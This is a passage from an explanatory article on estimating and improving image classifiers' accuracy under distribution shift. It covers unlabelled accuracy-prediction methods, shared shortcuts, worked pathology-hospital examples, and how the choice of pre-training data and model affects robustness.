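If the developers have unlabelled new images, they can train a density-ratio classifier to estimate how many are out-of-support. A small share is more informative than a large one. If only 5% of the new images are out-of-support, and the classifier has sorted them correctly, poor extrapolation can cause errors on at most 5% of the images. Most of a 15-point loss in accuracy must then have another cause.

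Even if 85% of the images are out-of-support, extrapolation may not be the problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from pre-training even on the out-of-support part of ImageNet-V2. The developers would need to know how accurate the model is on the out-of-support images, and researchers have proposed several methods for predicting this without labels.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

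*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new, unlabeled images. The method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. If the model is 91% accurate on the reference images, 91% of them are above the threshold. If only 80% of the new images are above it, ATC predicts 80% accuracy on the new images.

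Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compare networks with each other instead. Two networks agree on an input if they predict the same label, right or wrong, so measuring agreement takes no labels. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy falls on a line, agreement between pairs of networks does too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore fit the agreement line:

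Φ⁻¹(agreement_shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement_ref) + b

They then put a network's reference accuracy into the same equation. On WILDS-FMoW, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, so for a network with 60% reference accuracy it predicts a shifted accuracy of about 55%, compared with 53% from the actual accuracy line.

A refined version also accounts for how often the network in question agrees with the others. The table shows this version's average error and ATC's, in percentage points.

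| Shift | R² of the agreement line | Error using agreement | Error using ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| WILDS-FMoW | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17, tumour slides | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

Before trusting the agreement method's prediction, developers can check whether the points form a line. On the tumour slides, the points didn't form one. The method can also use copies saved during a single training run instead of many separately trained networks. With these copies, the average errors were 2.19 points on a CIFAR-10 shift and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and they match only for neural networks.

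*ODP-Bench* compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models, which is easier than predicting their accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, and the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
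| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.96 | 0.84 | 4 |
| WILDS-FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

The best method on Camelyon17 compares the mix of labels a model predicts on the new data with the mix in the validation data. It had a correlation of 0.80 there but −0.96 on Waterbirds, where it ranked the models almost exactly backwards. This is probably because the Waterbirds test contained only waterbirds on land. A perfect model would label every picture a waterbird, and the method would give it a poor score because that mix is very different from the validation mix.

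### When all the models share a shortcut

Suppose several cat and dog classifiers all rely on the setting alone. When the correlation reverses, their accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, but they still agree on every photograph, so an accuracy estimate based on agreement does not change. They are also as confident about an indoor dog as they were about an indoor cat, so ATC still predicts 90%.

*Accuracy on the Curve* found a milder form of this with 500 trained models per dataset. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when the training data had no spurious correlation. When the data had one, the models made similar mistakes because they had learned the same misleading feature. Agreement was therefore higher than accuracy, and predictions based on agreement were too optimistic.

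The agreement points also formed a curve in these cases, which could warn a careful developer. But the warning may not appear if all the models rely on the feature to the same degree. The baseline models in the tint experiment probably relied on it equally, and their points formed a strong line.

A model trained on different data might expose a shared shortcut. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that existing methods take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, and adds a large pre-trained model as a second source. This should help most when the second model doesn't rely on a similar shortcut.

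### Why no method works for every shift

The same unlabelled data can be compatible with very different accuracies. Suppose half the reference images show a tumour, and 90% of the tumour images and 30% of the normal ones are dark. A classifier that labels every dark image a tumour is 80% accurate. At a new hospital, 84% of the images are dark.

| What changed at the new hospital | Classifier's accuracy |
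|---|---|
| Tumours are more common, but each class looks the same as before (label shift) | 88% |
| Dark images are more common, but a dark image is as likely as before to show a tumour (covariate shift) | 77% |

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so a method that predicts one accuracy correctly must get the other wrong. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, we can determine the new accuracy only if our assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for a given input in the new data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that output a set of possible labels. More unlabelled data would not remove that limit, but an assumption such as label shift can.

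No method can guarantee that a pre-trained model will help when nothing is known about the shifted data. Every method depends on some assumption about what stays the same between the original and shifted data, and unlabelled inputs alone can't confirm that assumption.

### A small labelled sample

Testing on labelled images from the new hospital avoids most of these problems. If a model is right on 78% of 400 random images, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 100 images. The images should come from many patients, because images from the same slide resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of independent images.

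The developers can then check whether the errors fall on out-of-support images or on images where a suspected feature disagrees with the label. They may not need to annotate that feature in every image. *SpurCon* (2026) annotated only ten images per group and estimated the spurious feature for the rest. The estimates had an AUC (the chance that an image with the feature scores higher than one without it) of 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on chest X-rays and 80.9% on skin images.

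### Two hospitals with the same drop in accuracy

In each of two invented cases, a network trained from scratch is 91% accurate on the reference slides but only 78% accurate on 400 labelled images from a new hospital, where it makes 89 errors. Ink and diagnosis "agree" when a tumour image has ink or a normal image has none.

| Errors among the new images | Hospital with a new scanner | Hospital with different ink habits |
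|---|---|---|
| Out-of-support images | 84 of 340 | 5 of 20 |
| In-support images | 5 of 60 | 84 of 380 |
| Ink and diagnosis agree | 45 of 200 | 7 of 200 |
| Ink and diagnosis disagree | 44 of 200 | 82 of 200 |

At the hospital with the new scanner, 85% of the images are out-of-support. The network gets 25% of these wrong but only 8% of the others, which is about its error rate on the reference slides. Ink makes no difference to the error rate, so the problem looks like poor extrapolation.

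Before changing the model, the developers should check whether a new decision threshold would be enough, because a scanner can raise or lower a model's scores without making it worse at separating tumours from normal tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study that found a similar effect when the same slides went through different scanners. But here, 43 of the 84 out-of-support errors are missed tumours and 41 are false alarms, so moving the threshold would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other. The developers could also rescan some old slides on the new scanner. If accuracy falls on the same tissue, the scanner is responsible.

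They then fine-tune a pre-trained model and test it on the same 400 images. It corrects 58 of the old errors and makes 14 new ones, which raises accuracy by 11 points to 89%. The standard error of the gain is about 2 points, so the hospital should use the pre-trained model.

The other hospital has the same scanner as the old ones, and only 5% of its images are out-of-support. In the reference data, 85% of tumour images and 15% of normal images had ink. At the new hospital, half of each class has it. Nearly all the errors fall where ink and diagnosis disagree, and adding ink to clean images of normal tissue would confirm the cause. The developers compare three models:

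| Model | Reference accuracy | Accuracy at the new hospital | Worst group there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 91% | 78% | 58% |
| Pre-trained and fully fine-tuned | 92% | 80% | 61% |
| The same, with the final layer retrained on balanced groups | 90% | 90% | 88% |

Pre-training alone gains only about 2 points here. The hospital should use the rebalanced model, although a developer who looked only at reference accuracy would have ranked it last.

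### Which pre-training data help?

The hospital with the new scanner still had to choose which pre-trained models to test. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues examined which properties of the pre-training data matter. They pre-trained networks on altered versions of ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and fine-tuned them on about 129,000 iWildCam pictures. For each version, they plotted the networks' scores on new cameras against scores on the old ones and compared the resulting lines.

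| Pre-training data | Effective robustness on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images instead of 150,000 | Lower, but clearly better than training from scratch |
| 5,000 images | About the same as training from scratch |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 5 | Lower still, but clearly better than training from scratch |
| Only objects, compared with only animals | About the same |
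| Four times as many classes, with a quarter as many images in each | No difference |
| A third as many subclasses within each class | No difference |
| iNaturalist, compared with equally many ImageNet images | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractals | Much lower than with photographs, but better than training from scratch |
| 150,000 photo-like images from the image generator Stable Diffusion | About the same as with real photographs |

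The number of pre-training images mattered most, and even 25,000, about a fifth the size of the fine-tuning set, gave a clear gain. But the effect seems to level off. CLIP models pre-trained on 15 million to 400 million images fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

For the iWildCam shift, matching the kind of image in pre-training seems to have mattered more than matching its subject. Pictures of objects prepared a network for wildlife as well as pictures of animals did, and both were ordinary photographs, like the iWildCam pictures, whereas fractals were not. This is consistent with CLIP needing renditions in its training data to recognise renditions well.

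These results come mainly from iWildCam, where the line for the baseline is a loose fit. On some pairs of DomainNet styles, but not others, pre-trained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues leave open what distinguishes the shifts where pre-training helps.

### Comparing pre-trained models

In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (2022), Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on five distribution shifts. The table shows their results with ordinary training and simple image alterations. "Supervised" models learned from class labels. MoCo learned without labels by comparing images, and MAE by filling in hidden patches. ImageNet-21k has 14 million images, about 11 times as many as ImageNet. Scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, macro F1 for iWildCam, and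 average accuracy for the rest.

| Pre-trained model | Waterbirds | FMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, vision transformer | 84.7 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 47.5 |
| MoCo, ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 36.4 | 90.9 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| MAE, vision transformer | 81.7 | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| Supervised, vision transformer | 76.3 | 34.5 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 80.7 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
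| Supervised on ImageNet-21k, vision transformer | 88.5 | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 | 47.4 |
| Supervised on ImageNet-21k, ResNet-50 | 82.9 | 37.2 | 93.7 | 40.9 | 49.8 |

No model was best on every dataset. MAE was among the best on satellite images and tumour slides but the worst on wildlife. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that pre-training a model to fill in missing patches suits images with detail everywhere and no single main object. For recognising objects, they recommend supervised models pre-trained on as much data as possible.

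On Waterbirds, pre-training on the larger dataset raised the vision transformer's worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 88.5%. This gain doesn't establish that better pre-training removes a spurious correlation, because the researchers also balanced the groups in every training batch, which already corrected much of the skew. The table also doesn't adjust for reference accuracy.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) compared 100 models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. On OfficeHome, which has images of everyday objects in four styles, a ResNet-50 scored 62.7% with ordinary training and 64.7% with the best specialised method. A larger model with more pre-training data scored 87.4% with ordinary training. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, who ran the study, recommend choosing large models pre-trained on large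 datasets and avoiding models tuned closely to ImageNet. Some newer training recipes raised a ResNet's ImageNet accuracy but often lowered its accuracy on the new domains after fine-tuning.

This advice is mainly about new image styles and sources. When the problem is a spurious feature, size is a less reliable guide, as the UrbanCars results showed.

### Specialised models

Models pre-trained on data from a single field are not always more robust either:

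- **Satellite images.** *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found no accuracy advantage under shift for models pre-trained on satellite data over general ones. With only the final layer trained, the satellite models were also more overconfident, which could mislead a method like ATC.
- **Chest X-rays.** In *From Adults to Children* (2026), every model lost accuracy when it moved from adult patients to children. The strongest large pre-trained models lost less than ordinary networks pre-trained on ImageNet, but one specialised model, BioViL-T, lost the most when only its final layer was trained.
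- **3D medical scans.** The developers of *nnFoundation* (2026) report clear gains over training from scratch under realistic clinical shifts.
- **Tables of data.** *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that models pre-trained on real tables were the most accurate under shift, but did not lose less accuracy than the others.

For tumour slides, the evidence on whether size predicts robustness is mixed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) found only weak correlations, from 0.15 to 0.55, between a pathology model's number of parameters and its robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 models in which robustness correlated at 0.69 with the amount of training data. However, the study of identical slides on different scanners found that neither model size nor the scale of pre-training reliably predicted robustness.

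*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a test of ten pathology models. For nine of them, researchers could use the model's features to identify which hospital an image came from with 93% to 99% accuracy. If one hospital supplied most of the tumours in the reference data, a classifier built on such features could easily learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) proposes measuring this risk by gradually strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis and tracking how far performance falls. A hospital with slides from several sources could run the same test on each candidate model before choosing one.
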